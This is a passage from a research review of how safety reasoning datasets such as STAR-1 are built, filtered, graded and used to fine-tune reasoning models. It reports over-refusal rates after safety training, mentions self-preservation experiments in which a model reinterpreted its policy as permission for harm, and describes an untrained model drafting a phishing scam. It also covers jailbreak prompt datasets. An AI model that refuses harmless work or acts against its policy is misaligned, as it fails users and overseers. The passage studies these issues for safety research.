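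CADA's policies address the model directly, as the Model Spec does, and so avoid most of these problems, but they include too much. Jin and colleagues say they left out general aims such as benefiting humanity, because these are not strictly about safety and would make the text too long for weak models. Yet the printed policy on violent crime includes an instruction to help ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

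The surplus rules end up in the traces. In one of CADA's training examples, the user asks for an untraceable poison. The trace cites the rule against facilitating violent crime, which is enough to decide the answer. It then cites two defaults, assuming good intentions and being as helpful as possible, and sets both aside. A student model trained on this learns to recite two rules that had no effect on the answer.

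None of the three projects tested whether a different wording of the same rules would produce better traces or a safer student. Wang and colleagues varied the quality of the traces and removed the reasoning altogether, but kept the policies fixed. Kumarage and colleagues compared ways of generating traces under one list of policies. Jin and colleagues compared their detailed policies with a much shorter set of rules with added cases, which changed both the length and the kind of guidance. Wording could matter a good deal. In Li and colleagues' self-preservation experiments, explaining the purpose of each rule made one model far less likely to reinterpret its policy as permission for harm.

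A newer approach starts from the policy, so requests don't need to be classified. In *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a strong model reads a policy and invents requests that would violate it, so every request comes with the right policy. The student model then learns the policy by context distillation. This makes it practical to cover a specialised field. On one benchmark, which scores harmfulness from 1 to 5, the average for Qwen2.5-7B's answers fell from 3.9 to 2.1 with policies for law and from 4.3 to 2.2 with policies for finance. But the method requires a clear, usable policy, and *PolicyAlign* acknowledges that real ones may be long, ambiguous or partly overlapping, and may need interpretation before training.

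### Policies written by a search agent

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, published in April 2026, ask whether a language model can write the policy itself. OpenAI had described in 2023 how GPT-4 could find ambiguities in draft policies, but people still wrote the drafts. The new system, Deep Policy Research, needs only a short definition of the harm and access to Google. Llama 3.3 70B then repeats three steps:

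1. It reads an outline of the current draft and writes search queries aimed at the gaps.
2. It extracts candidate rules from the results, each with a supporting quotation. It removes irrelevant rules, merges duplicates and resolves conflicts.
3. It gives every rule a keyphrase. A clustering algorithm groups the rules by keyphrase, and the model names and summarises each group. These groups become the outline for the next round.

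Three rounds are enough. When the researchers ran five for harassment, the first produced over 74% of the final rules.

To measure the quality of a policy, Wu and colleagues put it in the prompt of a fixed model, the reader, which labels content as safe or unsafe. Only the policy changes between runs, so this is a cleaner test of policy text than any of the trace projects carried out. The score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged items that really are unsafe) with recall R (the share of unsafe items that the reader flags):

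F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The first test used OpenAI's moderation benchmark, with separate policies for sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reader, the average F1 was 0.752 when the prompt contained only the definition and 0.792 when it contained the generated policy. With Qwen2.5 7B, the score rose from 0.810 to 0.831. OpenAI's general-purpose research agent started from the same definitions and produced policies that scored 0.776 with Llama and 0.800 with Qwen, which was lower than Qwen's score with the definition alone. Wu and colleagues report that their system beat the definition in every domain, but their figures show small losses for Llama on sexual content and for Qwen on hate.

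The second test compared the system's policy text with text written by human experts. The advertising company Taboola, which took part in the research, has a detailed policy for judging adverts. The researchers removed one section at a time or replaced it with a generated version, then had GPT-4o review adverts using the policy. Averaged over four sections, F1 was 0.68 with the section missing, 0.75 with the generated version and 0.85 with the experts' version. The generated text produced a little under half of the improvement that the experts' text did. It almost matched the experts' text on exploitative and misleading adverts. On financial claims it scored 0.60 against 0.83, because the experts' rules included company-specific standards and disclaimers that are hard to find on the open web.

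Three senior content reviewers also rated the generated rules, but their ratings did not predict these results well. They gave the financial rules the highest marks for usefulness within the company, although those rules performed worst relative to the experts' text. They gave the lowest marks to the rules on misleading adverts, which performed nearly as well as the experts' text. The reviewers agreed on the financial rules about as often as chance would predict. A developer who approves a machine-written policy because it reads well could easily be wrong about how well it will work.

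Some of the rules are bad. The system derived one from a news article about the language of sex offenders, which says that sexual messages often use fewer first-person pronouns. It derived another from a page about cultural differences, which says that violent messages may contain innocent-looking idioms that desensitise people to violence. The page's examples were "kill two birds with one stone" and "bite the bullet". Traces written under this second rule would treat harmless figures of speech as warning signs and teach the student the kind of over-refusal that XSTest measures.

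Even the sensible rules would need more work before they could guide a trace. Most of them describe what harmful content looks like, for example that harassment may involve coded words that signal other abusers to attack a target. Such descriptions are enough for a moderation model, which only labels text. A generator also has to respond to the user, so the rules would need guidance on how to respond, which makes up most of STAR-1's policies.

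## Where the harmful prompts come from and how they are selected

Wang and colleagues took all the requests in STAR-1 from 18 public datasets. They gathered 529,816 prompts and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. They kept the 2,368 whose traces and answers earned perfect grades, then selected a balanced set of 1,000 from these.

### Eighteen datasets with few independent origins

Five of the 18 datasets supply almost 98% of the raw prompts:

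| Dataset | Prompts | Share | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 261,000 | 49% | Machine-written, using material from real chat logs |
| BeaverTails | 185,100 | 35% | Anthropic's red-teaming data, plus model-generated material |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 36,300 | 7% | BeaverTails, plus model-generated material |
| SALAD-Bench | 21,300 | 4% | Other datasets, expanded with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| ALERT | 14,800 | 3% | Anthropic's red-teaming data, expanded with templates |

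Wang and colleagues wanted prompts that differed in style as well as topic, so they mixed human-written prompts, machine-written prompts and prompts made from templates, which are sentence patterns with slots that a program fills in. Their source table lists only four datasets as purely human-written, and these contain 600 prompts, about 0.1% of the total. Seven other datasets are machine-written and seven are mixed. The mixed datasets include many prompts that people wrote, mostly for Anthropic.

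The raw total also overstates the number of harmful requests. It takes in almost all of WildJailbreak, benign prompts included.

Many of the 18 datasets take prompts from the same sources or from each other. In 2022 Anthropic published a collection of red-teaming conversations, in which people tried to get a model to give harmful answers. BeaverTails, ALERT, SafetyInstructions, AttaQ and HEx-PHI sample from it directly, and PKU-SafeRLHF samples from BeaverTails. Two more, GPTFuzz and QHarm, draw on a related Anthropic dataset about harmlessness. These eight hold around 240,000 prompts, or 45% of the pool, and WildJailbreak accounts for most of the rest. UltraSafety, a small dataset, expands prompts from MaliciousInstruct, another small dataset among the 18.

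Several of the eight add new prompts, so 45% is an upper limit on what comes from Anthropic. But removing duplicates doesn't fill gaps inherited from a shared source. If the people probing a 2022 model seldom asked about cloning a relative's voice, for example, datasets built from their conversations will probably have few such requests too.

AIDSAFE and CADA also take their harmful prompts from BeaverTails, but with less variety. Kumarage and colleagues took 5,000 different prompts from BeaverTails, which covers 14 areas of harm. Jin and colleagues used a smaller release, BeaverTails-30K, to compare rules with cases, and kept 500 examples after GPT-4o had filtered the traces. For CADA, they drew 500 harmful requests from BeaverTails at random, without filtering. Random sampling preserves any imbalance in the source. Election requests, for example, were so rare among those Jin and colleagues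 had classified that a random sample of 500 would more likely than not contain none.

Other projects now take prompts from STAR-1's pool, because Wang and colleagues released all 41,000 examples as well as the final 1,000. *EASE* (2025), a method for small models, takes 10,000 harmful queries from the larger set, and *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) takes 3,000 prompts from the STAR datasets, so gaps in the pool carry over to these projects.

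### Removing duplicates and test questions

Much of the drop from 529,816 to 40,961 prompts comes from repetition. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes over 330,000 question-answer pairs built on roughly 16,000 different prompts, so each prompt appears about 20 times with different answers. The 185,100 BeaverTails entries in STAR-1's pool can therefore contain only about 16,000 different prompts. Deleting exact repeats from this one dataset would account for about a third of all the prompts removed.

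To catch near-repeats as well, Wang and colleagues ran three filters in sequence:

1. **Word sequences.** The first filter looks for runs of *n* consecutive words that two prompts share. "How do I get rid of a body?" and "How do I get rid of a stolen car?" share a run of seven words, so they match if *n* is 7 or less and don't match if it is 8. Wang and colleagues used an *n* of 5 or 6 for large or low-quality datasets, which deletes more, and 7 or 8 for small or good ones.
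2. **TF-IDF similarity.** The second filter ignores word order and compares vocabulary. It turns each prompt into a list of word weights. A word's weight is its frequency in the prompt multiplied by log(*M*/*m*), where *M* is the number of prompts and *m* is the number that contain the word. Rare words such as "ricin" thus count for much more than "how". The similarity of two prompts with weight lists *a* and *b* is the cosine (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical proportions. The cut-off is 0.6.
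3. **Sentence embeddings.** A small language model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, converts each prompt to a vector so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. This filter can match "How do I launder cash?" with "What makes dirty money look clean?", which have no words in common. The cut-off is 0.7.

All three filters measure how similar two prompts are, not whether they should get the same answer, so they treat a harmful request and a harmless one with nearly the same wording as duplicates. This matters little for STAR-1, which discards harmless requests anyway. Anyone who wants such pairs in their training data would have to filter harmful and harmless prompts separately or add the harmless counterparts afterwards.

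Wang and colleagues also used the same filters for decontamination, which means deleting training prompts that are too close to the test prompts. Otherwise, a student could do well on a test question by remembering the answer from training. They kept the cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.7 and fixed the word sequence at eight words. A test question with fewer than eight words can't share an eight-word sequence with a training prompt, so only the other two filters can catch matches for short questions.

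Decontamination removes close copies of test prompts, but the remaining training prompts can still resemble the test. WildJailbreak is the largest source of STAR-1's prompts and also one of its four safety tests, which uses 250 randomly drawn jailbreaks. Some WildJailbreak prompts presumably remain in STAR-1's final 1,000, because the selection was meant to preserve the variety of sources. The same process produced these prompts and the test prompts, using the same set of tactics. Wang and colleagues describe WildJailbreak as containing out-of-distribution cases, meaning cases unlike those in training, which seems too generous. Kumarage and colleagues are more careful, labeling their held-out BeaverTails prompts an in-domain test and using WildChat as the out-of-domain one.

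### Balancing what is left

GPT-4o graded the trace and answer for each remaining prompt on three criteria, and only 5.8% of the examples got full marks on all of them. The 2,368 survivors were unevenly spread, so Wang and colleagues thinned out the crowded parts. Let *N* be the number of examples left, *N_s* the number that share an example's source and *N_c* the number that share its category. The two shares are

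p_s = N_s / N and p_c = N_c / N,

and the example's discard score is

p_s · p_c if both shares are at least average, and 0 otherwise.

The program deletes the example with the highest score, recalculates the scores, and repeats until 1,000 examples are left. If each example has one category, the average share would be 1/18 (5.6%) for each of the 18 sources and 1/8 (12.5%) for each of the eight categories.

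As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 800 of the 2,368 examples come from one source and 600 belong to one category. The score of an example in both groups is the product of the two shares, 0.338 × 0.253 = 0.086. An example in the same category from a source with 300 examples scores 0.127 × 0.253 = 0.032, so it is kept for now. An example from the 800-example source in a category of only 150 scores 0, because 150 out of 2,368 is below the average share for a category.

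Wang and colleagues use the score, which they call a "discard probability", to rank examples rather than to draw them at random. Every example with the same source and category gets the same score, so the rule identifies a crowded group but not which of its members to drop. The grades can't break the tie either, because every remaining example has perfect grades.

The rule never removes examples from small sources such as SimpleSafetyTests, which has only 100 prompts, because their source share is always below average. This is a sensible way to keep the few purely human-written prompts that reach this stage. But the rule counts BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF as two sources although one samples from the other, so the sources it preserves are less diverse than they appear. It also can't add examples to a thin category. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that STAR-1 is still uneven because some categories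 had few examples with perfect grades from the start.

### The argument for small datasets

Wang and colleagues expected 1,000 examples to be enough for safety training because similarly small sets had worked for general and mathematical abilities. By their summary, LIMA (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 curated examples and got results comparable to those of models trained on far more. LIMO (2025) used 817 examples to beat models trained on 100 times as much mathematical data, and s1 (2025) cut 59,000 reasoning examples down to 1,000.

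The usual explanation for such results is that the model learned the ability in its original training and needs only a few examples to bring it out. That fits what is known about refusals, since models that fall for a jailbreak can often produce a safe answer to it if sampled enough times. But a safety policy also contains conventions, such as when to offer a helpline, that a model cannot work out from general knowledge of harm. The examples must also cover many kinds of request. If 1,000 examples were spread evenly over SALAD-Bench's 66 categories, each category would get about 15.

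Direct evidence suggests that using forty times as much training data improves safety only slightly. Wang and colleagues trained two student models on SafeChain, an open set of safety traces that do not cite policies, using either 1,000 random examples or all 40,000. The larger set raised the average safety rate from 66.1% to 71.3% for the student with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 67.1% to 70.6% for the one with 7 billion.

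Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, made similar comparisons on ordinary safety data, without traces that cite policies. They trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on 2,400 random examples from TRIDENT-Edge, a set of 19,000 machine-written harmful prompts. It gave unsafe answers 2.3% of the time, compared with 2.0% when trained on the full set. The gap was larger for WildJailbreak, at 17.7% with a random sample and 10.8% with the full set, but it almost disappeared when they trained a Qwen model instead.

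These small sets were random samples, so a model can learn to refuse without carefully selected prompts. But the Llama model trained on the random TRIDENT sample also refused 52% of harmless test prompts. Training on Li and colleagues' own set of 2,400 prompts, half of them harmless but dangerous-sounding, lowered this to 28%, with unsafe answers at 4.4%. When the researchers used 2,400 selected harmful prompts and no harmless ones, the model refused 56% of harmless requests. Including harmless prompts evidently affected over-refusal more than the choice of harmful prompts did. STAR-1's 1,000 examples are all harmful, and Wang and colleagues later had to add benign ones.

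Selection did help with safety in a narrower test. Li and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which people can interpret, such as "financial misconduct and fraud". They looked for features that are more active on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones, then repeatedly picked the prompt that added the most new features per word. They divided by length because long prompts activate more features, so they would otherwise have tended to pick long jailbreaks over simple harmful questions. Choosing 1,200 prompts this way gave an average unsafe rate of 8.9% over six tests, compared with 13.1% for 1,200 random prompts.

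Li and colleagues conclude that wide coverage of harms makes the difference, but coverage may not be the whole explanation. If it were, their control set, chosen to cover as few features as possible, should have done clearly worse than the random set. It scored 13.2%, about the same as the random set.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) also reports that a small selection can replace a large set. It starts with 40,000 WildJailbreak examples and selects those on which a reasoning model's internal tendency to refuse collapses just before it answers. Fine-tuning on 700 of these gave about the same safety as fine-tuning on the full set. Selection with the Llama Guard classifier needed 5,616 examples for a similar result, and selection by keywords needed 21,566. The best criterion of the three depended on where the particular model goes wrong.

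### Selecting by difficulty

STAR-1 filters prompts by their wording, the grade given to another model's trace, and the size of their group, without testing the student model on them. A prompt that the student already refuses every time can therefore pass every filter, and training on it will teach the student little except perhaps how to explain the refusal.

Several projects therefore choose prompts that the model gets wrong. According to *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026), UnsafeChain takes hard prompts that at first draw unsafe outputs and trains on corrected ones. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines difficulty as one minus a reward score and weights its sampling toward prompts of moderate difficulty. *Beyond Safe Answers* samples five responses per prompt at different levels of randomness. GPT-4o-mini scores the trace and the answer separately from 1 to 5, and a prompt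 is kept only if both scores vary by at least one point across the five responses. This removes prompts that the model handles equally well or badly every time.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested whether choosing hard prompts is better than choosing at random. They took 5,000 harmful jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and sampled 64 answers to each from Llama 3 8B. Three safety classifiers voted on every answer, and the share of harmful answers became the prompt's difficulty:

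difficulty = (number of answers judged harmful) / 64.

Just over half of the jailbreaks (2,607) never worked in 64 tries. Five always worked, which left no safe answer to use as a training target. The remaining 2,388 were usable, but many were easy to resist. In the easier half, about three-quarters succeeded at most three times in 64.

The researchers then trained on either the hardest half of the usable prompts or a random half, each paired with one of the model's own safe answers. In a second pair of runs they alternated these with harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. On held-out WildJailbreak prompts the results were:

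| Training prompts | Successful attacks | Refusals of harmless jailbreak-style prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.5% | 22.4% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% |
| Random half plus harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% |
| Hardest half plus harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% |

Training on hard prompts made the model safer but also more likely to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. When harmless prompts were included, choosing the hardest half instead of a random half prevented about a third of the remaining successful attacks but raised over-refusal by 19 points. A smaller Llama model showed the same tradeoff. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the random half teaches finer distinctions because it includes easier jailbreaks. Whether or not they are right, the results count against the idea that harder training prompts are always better.

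Their model had already been through safety training on examples that contained no reasoning about a policy. The R1-based students that Wang and colleagues trained were much less safe at the start, so fewer of the prompts would have been wasted on them. A prompt's difficulty also depends on the model, so a fixed public dataset like STAR-1 can't be equally hard for every student. This is one practical argument for selecting by quality rather than difficulty.

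### Selecting near the boundary

Another approach is to look for prompts close to the line between what a model should refuse and what it should answer. These include harmful requests worded innocently and innocent requests worded alarmingly, which the model has to judge by content instead of tone.

López-Ávila and colleagues studied this line within a single topic, politics. Under their policy, a model should refuse requests for propaganda or targeted manipulation but answer factual questions about the same election. The student, Qwen3-8B, generates its own training examples. It is prompted with an instruction to refuse and writes a trace and an answer, and a classifier then checks that the result is a refusal. The method is otherwise context distillation, with a short instruction in place of a policy.

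To mark the boundary, they had a generator turn each harmful prompt into a harmful paraphrase and a harmless counterpart. They tested the students on 1,539 held-out pairs. A student trained only on refusals refused 91.9% of the harmful prompts and 32.9% of the harmless ones. Adding about 5,000 harmless counterparts to the training data cut refusals of harmless prompts to 4.2%, while refusals of harmful prompts fell only to 87.7%. That is a far better tradeoff than Gupta and colleagues got from hard prompts, although the two experiments differ in so many ways that the comparison is loose. The real gain could also be smaller, because the held-out pairs come from an earlier version of the same generation process and the researchers had not finished checking them for near-duplicates of the training data.

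Li and colleagues make boundary prompts with two models. One rewrites a harmless prompt to sound more dangerous until a safety classifier flags it, and the other checks that it is still harmless. A professional content reviewer examined 200 of the results and found 91% suitable. The other 9% were plainly harmful or too innocent to be useful, so a set like this will contain a few errors in the examples meant to teach the student precision.

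None of this material appears in STAR-1, which leaves out disputed requests by design.

### Do perfect grades favour easy cases?

Keeping only traces with full marks may further reduce the share of borderline requests in STAR-1. This is an inference, but a plausible one. A request for help with threatening witnesses needs one rule and a short argument. For a request that mixes a legitimate purpose with a risky one, the generator has to weigh several rules, so it has more chances to make a mistake and the judge has more reasons to take off a point. If the judge gave perfect grades to 10% of traces for simple requests and 2% for complicated ones (invented figures), an evenly split pool would produce a training set with five simple requests for every complicated one.

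López-Ávila and colleagues found a similar problem in their own pipeline. When the model got one attempt at each refusal, 8,009 prompts (19.9%) produced no acceptable trace. An ordinary pipeline would have dropped these prompts, which the researchers say may be the hardest examples. Retrying with progressively stronger instructions left only 79 prompts without a refusal. However, they do not claim that recovering the hard prompts produced a better student, and the student trained on the more complete set refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts at one checkpoint.

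Wang and colleagues compared their 1,000 perfect-grade examples with 1,000 that had lower grades, and the students trained on the perfect ones were safer. This supports filtering out poor traces, but it doesn't show whether the filter also favours easy prompts, because the two sets could differ in prompt difficulty as well as trace quality, and most of the tests consist of clearly harmful requests. A more direct check would be to regenerate traces for the rejected prompts until some of them got perfect grades, then train one student on those and another on the original 1,000. With trace quality held equal, any difference on borderline requests would come from the prompts.

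## How STAR-1 generates and grades a trace

Wang and colleagues generate all of STAR-1's traces from one prompt template, which they fill in with a harmful request and the policy for its category. DeepSeek-R1 writes a trace and an answer, and GPT-4o then grades both. The request about threatening witnesses is a useful example because readers can compare the finished trace with the rule it cites.

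### The generation prompt

The template presents the request as an instruction from a user to an assistant, with directions for R1 to give the best possible answer that follows the policies. The policy text comes next, followed by a paragraph of instructions on how to reason.

R1 has to analyse its proposed answer for compliance, correctness and helpfulness before giving it. Reasoning models already use their traces to improve their answers, but they may not consider whether to answer at all. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a deceptive email to steal banking details. Without their training, a reasoning model plans the email, notes that the wording shouldn't be too vague, and writes a polished scam. The compliance check makes R1 reason about whether it should answer the request. The checks for correctness and helpfulness presumably make R1 less likely to refuse automatically,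 though they can have little effect when nearly all the requests in the set call for refusal.

R1 must also cite the relevant policy excerpts, and the template suggests the wording "Safety policy section X says that ...". The citation lets the rule influence the answer and puts the rule in the training data.

R1 should also leave out irrelevant sections. Each policy has three rules, and most harmful requests need only one of them. Without this limit, R1 could recite all three every time, and the student would learn to recite rules instead of choosing between them. However, the student learns only about the rules R1 cites, and R1 will seldom cite the rules for academic discussion or ambiguous requests.

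Next, R1 decides whether to refuse, safe-complete or comply. OpenAI's original instruction included only refusal and compliance. Safe completion matters most for requests about self-harm.

R1's oddest instruction is to think of the policies "as your memory, not as input from the user". OpenAI puts the policy in the system prompt, separate from the user's message, but the STAR-1 template puts the request and the policy in one block of text. Without this instruction, R1 might write "the policy you gave me", and the student would learn to refer to a document that nobody had given it. A student that had learned to expect policies from users might also be easier to fool with a fake one.

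Traces that refer to missing text can easily get into a dataset. When Wang and colleagues later made harmless examples to reduce over-refusal, one request was about how to send the boss a link with tips on computer security. R1's trace refers to an "example response" that used a particular website, but the request contains no such example. GPT-4o gave this trace full marks, as it did every trace in the harmless set.

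Finally, the answer should contain only the reply to the user, so the student learns to keep its discussion of the rules in the trace. In the witness example, R1 refuses without mentioning any policy.

### What the witness trace takes from the policy

R1's trace is just under 150 words. R1 calls the request a serious issue, then picks out the harassment policy and writes, "Section 1 says I should refuse any request that involves attacking or threatening individuals."

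The actual rule is headed "Refusal or Redirection". It requires the model to refuse when a user asks for hateful or harassing content, such as an insult about a protected group. R1 uses it as follows:

| R1's text | Harassment policy | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| "Section 1" | The first of three numbered rules | Right number, but the word "section" comes from the generation prompt |
| Refuse requests that involve "attacking or threatening individuals" | Refuse requests for "hateful or harassing content" | Paraphrased and widened |
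| "Redirection" is not appropriate | The word appears in the rule's heading | Word borrowed, judgement added |
| Respect others' privacy and safety | Nothing comparable | Added |
| "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request." | The same sentence, as a sample refusal | Quoted exactly, but in the answer |

R1 was prompted to include excerpts from the policy, but its trace contains none. The only full sentence that matches the policy is the refusal in the answer, which is so common that R1 might have written it without seeing the policy.

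The paraphrase also changes the rule. Read literally, the rule covers content that the model would write, but the user in this case wants addresses and would make the threats in person. R1's version covers any request that involves a threat. This is R1's own interpretation of the policy's purpose, though a sensible one. The policy's objective mentions content that attacks people, but threats appear nowhere in the policy. R1 probably took the word "threat" from the request.

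The privacy policy covers requests for addresses, so it would have applied directly, but R1 may not have had it in its prompt. R1's trace still raised privacy, but only as something to mention in the answer. Evidently, only some of R1's objections to the request came from the policy in its prompt. R1 also called the request serious before checking any rule, much as o1 reached a provisional verdict on the encoded request before checking OpenAI's policy.

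### Training on rules the student cannot see

Wang and colleagues remove the policy and the rest of the prompt before training, so the student has to learn to write "Section 1 says" when its prompt contains no Section 1. They train it on the 1,000 examples for five epochs.

The student could do this more easily by learning a stock phrase than by learning what the policies contain. The first rule in all eight policies calls for some kind of refusal. In the privacy, violence and crime policies it is a plain refusal, in the self-harm policy it is a refusal to give instructions along with an offer of support, and in the misinformation policy it is a refusal to produce statements known to be false. Since the requests are all harmful, a sentence such as "Section 1 says I should refuse" will suit almost any of them, and the student would only have to fill in the name of the policy.

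A citation in the student's trace can therefore mean several things. In the most ambitious account, OpenAI's, the model has learned the policies and retrieves the relevant text for each new request. A STAR-1 student could do this only in part, because it is never given a whole policy. At best it retrieves a blend of R1's paraphrases. If many traces attribute a rule about threats to the harassment policy, the student learns to do the same, even if the policy doesn't contain that rule.

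The citation could also work as a label. When the student writes "harassment policy", it classifies the request, and the tokens that follow depend on that classification. This could make a refusal more likely even if the student recalls the rule badly or not at all. A label may be enough for plainly harmful requests. It would help less when a historian wants to discuss racist propaganda, because the answer then depends on an exception in the policy's second rule.

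Alternatively, the citation might have no effect on the student model's decision. The model might recognise the wording of a harmful request, be set to refuse from the first token, and cite a policy only because the training examples do so at that point. Its trace would read the same as one in which the policy had determined the decision.

Wang and colleagues print part of a trained student's trace for the banking request. The student cites the privacy policy and writes that the user is trying to deceive by sharing financial information without consent. But a phisher wants to obtain the information, not share it. The student chose a policy that fits and gave the right answer, but it wrongly explained why the policy applied. The citation looks more like a label than the result of careful retrieval, although a single excerpt isn't enough to tell. Testing this would require experiments that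 change the policy or the trace and check whether the answer changes too.

### GPT-4o's three scales

GPT-4o receives the request, the trace, the answer and the policy text that R1 had. It scores the trace and answer from 0 to 10 on three scales, which Wang and colleagues define as follows, in shortened form:

| Score | Safety | Relevance of cited rules | Soundness of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
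| 10 | Fully safe and ethical | Only relevant rules, with their specific content | Perfectly logical and in line with the answer |
| 8–9 | Slightly risky wording | 9: only relevant rules, with most of the content. 8: one or two unnecessary rules | Minor gaps or missing steps |
| 6–7 | Minor harmful elements, largely mitigated | Several unnecessary rules, with brief and poorly integrated content | Some inconsistencies or unclear steps |
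| 4–5 | Moderately harmful content | Wrong rules or key ones missing; policies named but not explained | Major flaws |
| 2–3 | Clearly problematic or misleading | Almost entirely irrelevant; only policy names | Illogical or self-contradictory |
| 0–1 | Completely harmful | Relevant rules ignored, or a flood of unnecessary ones | Incoherent or missing |

The relevance scale is what distinguishes STAR-1's traces from ordinary safety reasoning. Suppose R1 had written that the first harassment rule forbids helping with harassing content and that this user wants the witnesses' addresses to harass them. That trace cites one relevant rule, gives its content and connects it to the request, so it should get a 10. If R1 had added that the third rule allows clarifying questions, though none are needed here, the score should drop to about 8. If it had written only that the request goes against the harassment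 policy, the score should be 5 or lower, because the trace names a policy without explaining it.

A trace can also get a 5 by quoting the wrong rule at length, for instance the one on academic discussion of hate speech. This teaches the student something false, which is a different fault from giving a bare policy name that teaches it little about the policy. The scale combines whether R1 chose the right rule with how much of the rule it reproduced, so a middling score doesn't show which of them went badly. GPT-4o doesn't explain the score either, because the grading prompt tells it to return only the three numbers.

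On the safety scale, Wang and colleagues ask for traces and answers that are helpful, honest and harmless, but the descriptions of individual scores don't mention helpfulness. A bare refusal could therefore get a 10 for safety even where the policy allows a safe completion. GPT-4o might still take off points, since its final instruction is to judge by the policy as well as the three scales, but none of the scales penalises excessive caution. Wang and colleagues graded their harmless examples with a different rubric, which has a separate score for how fully the model answered the question.

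### What survives the filter

Wang and colleagues keep a trace only if it scores 10 on all three scales, and 2,368 of the 40,961 traces did. The illustrated trace for the banking request scored 9, 7 and 8, so it would fail on every scale.

This rule reduces three eleven-point scales to a single pass or fail, and it sets the cutoff where the distinctions between scores are finest. On relevance, a 9 means the trace "mostly" includes the policy's content, while a 10 means it uses the specific content. Two careful human graders could easily disagree about which score the witness trace deserves.

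The filter should still remove several faults that a student would otherwise copy:

- R1 cites a rule from the right policy that doesn't fit the request.
- R1 names the policy without giving any of its content.
- R1 pads the trace with rules that have no bearing on the decision. CADA's trace about the untraceable poison, which brings up two defaults only to set them aside, would lose points for this.
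- R1 contradicts itself, for example by concluding that it must refuse and then answering the question.

The grading is much less likely to catch a wrongly assigned category, and it may also miss misquotations. GPT-4o has the policy in its prompt and could compare the citation with the rule, but none of the scales measures the paraphrase's accuracy. Wang and colleagues present the witness trace as an example from STAR-1, so it must have received three perfect scores, even though it cites Section 1 for a rule about threats that the section doesn't contain.

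When most candidates are poor, even a strict filter with a low error rate can pass many flawed traces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 of the traces deserved full marks and half of those got them, while GPT-4o wrongly gave full marks to 3.5% of the rest. About 1,000 good traces and 1,360 flawed ones would pass. That is close to the actual total, and more than half of the surviving traces would be flawed. The real error rates are unknown, and Wang and colleagues report no comparison with human graders. Training on traces that averaged 7.7 produced less safe students, so the scores do contain some information, but this shows only that the perfect-scoring set was better on the whole.

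The filter can't detect whether a cited policy affected R1's decision. R1 was already a finished chat model when it was given STAR-1's policies, and even without them it might well have refused to help a user threaten witnesses. GPT-4o grades only the text, so R1 could write the same trace and get the same scores whether it refused because of the policy or because of its earlier training. OpenAI reduced this problem by generating its traces with a model that had no safety training.

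For a related task, researchers have built a check that doesn't rely on how the reasoning reads. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained a model that judges whether a user's input violates policies supplied in its prompt. The model can reason about a policy first or give its verdict straight away. When it chooses to reason during reinforcement learning, the researchers also sample a verdict on the same input and policy without reasoning, and compare the two. The reward for correctness then depends on what the reasoning changed:

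| Verdict without reasoning | Verdict with reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.5 |
| Right | Right | +1.0 if the case was hard, +0.8 if it was easy |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.25 |

Well-written reasoning that makes no difference therefore scores lower than reasoning that corrects a mistake. Kazemi Rad and colleagues keep the policy in the prompt for both verdicts, so they measure the effect of the reasoning rather than the policy. A version for STAR-1 would have R1 answer each request with and without the policy, and would record where the two answers differ. The answers probably wouldn't differ often for requests like the one about witnesses, and a dataset with few differences gives the student few examples of a rule changing a decision.

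The scale for sound reasoning may even penalize the traces that would be most useful here. If R1 begins to draft a helpful answer, finds that a rule forbids part of it, and changes course, the rule has clearly affected the answer. But GPT-4o could treat the change as an inconsistency and give the trace an 8. If R1 instead condemns the request in the second sentence, the trace contains no such change to penalize. This is a guess about how GPT-4o grades, but other researchers could test it by looking for changes of course in the rejected examples, which UCSC-VLAA, the research group behind STAR-1, has made public.

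## What fine-tuning on STAR-1 changed

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five reasoning models on STAR-1's 1,000 examples. All five became much safer, and their scores on mathematics, coding and science changed little. But the training also made at least some of the models refuse many harmless requests, and no experiment has shown how much of the safety improvement came from citing policies.

### Five students and forty updates

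The students are R1-distilled models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. R1 also wrote STAR-1's traces, so the students already reasoned in a similar style before safety training.

Training is short. Wang and colleagues updated the parameters after every 128 examples, so five passes through the data take 40 updates. Training the student with 8 billion parameters took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards.

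Llama Guard graded the students' responses to 313 StrongREJECT prompts, 100 from JBB-Behaviors, 370 from WildChat and 250 from WildJailbreak. The safety average below weights these four tests equally, and the reasoning average does the same for five tests: AIME 2024 and MATH-500 (mathematics), HumanEval (programming), GPQA Diamond (science) and MMLU-Pro (general knowledge). The "chat version" is the ordinary safety-trained model of the same family and size.

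| Student | Safety before | Safety after | Safety of chat version | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 81.6 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 80.7 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 85.0 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5 | 95.6 | 86.5 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
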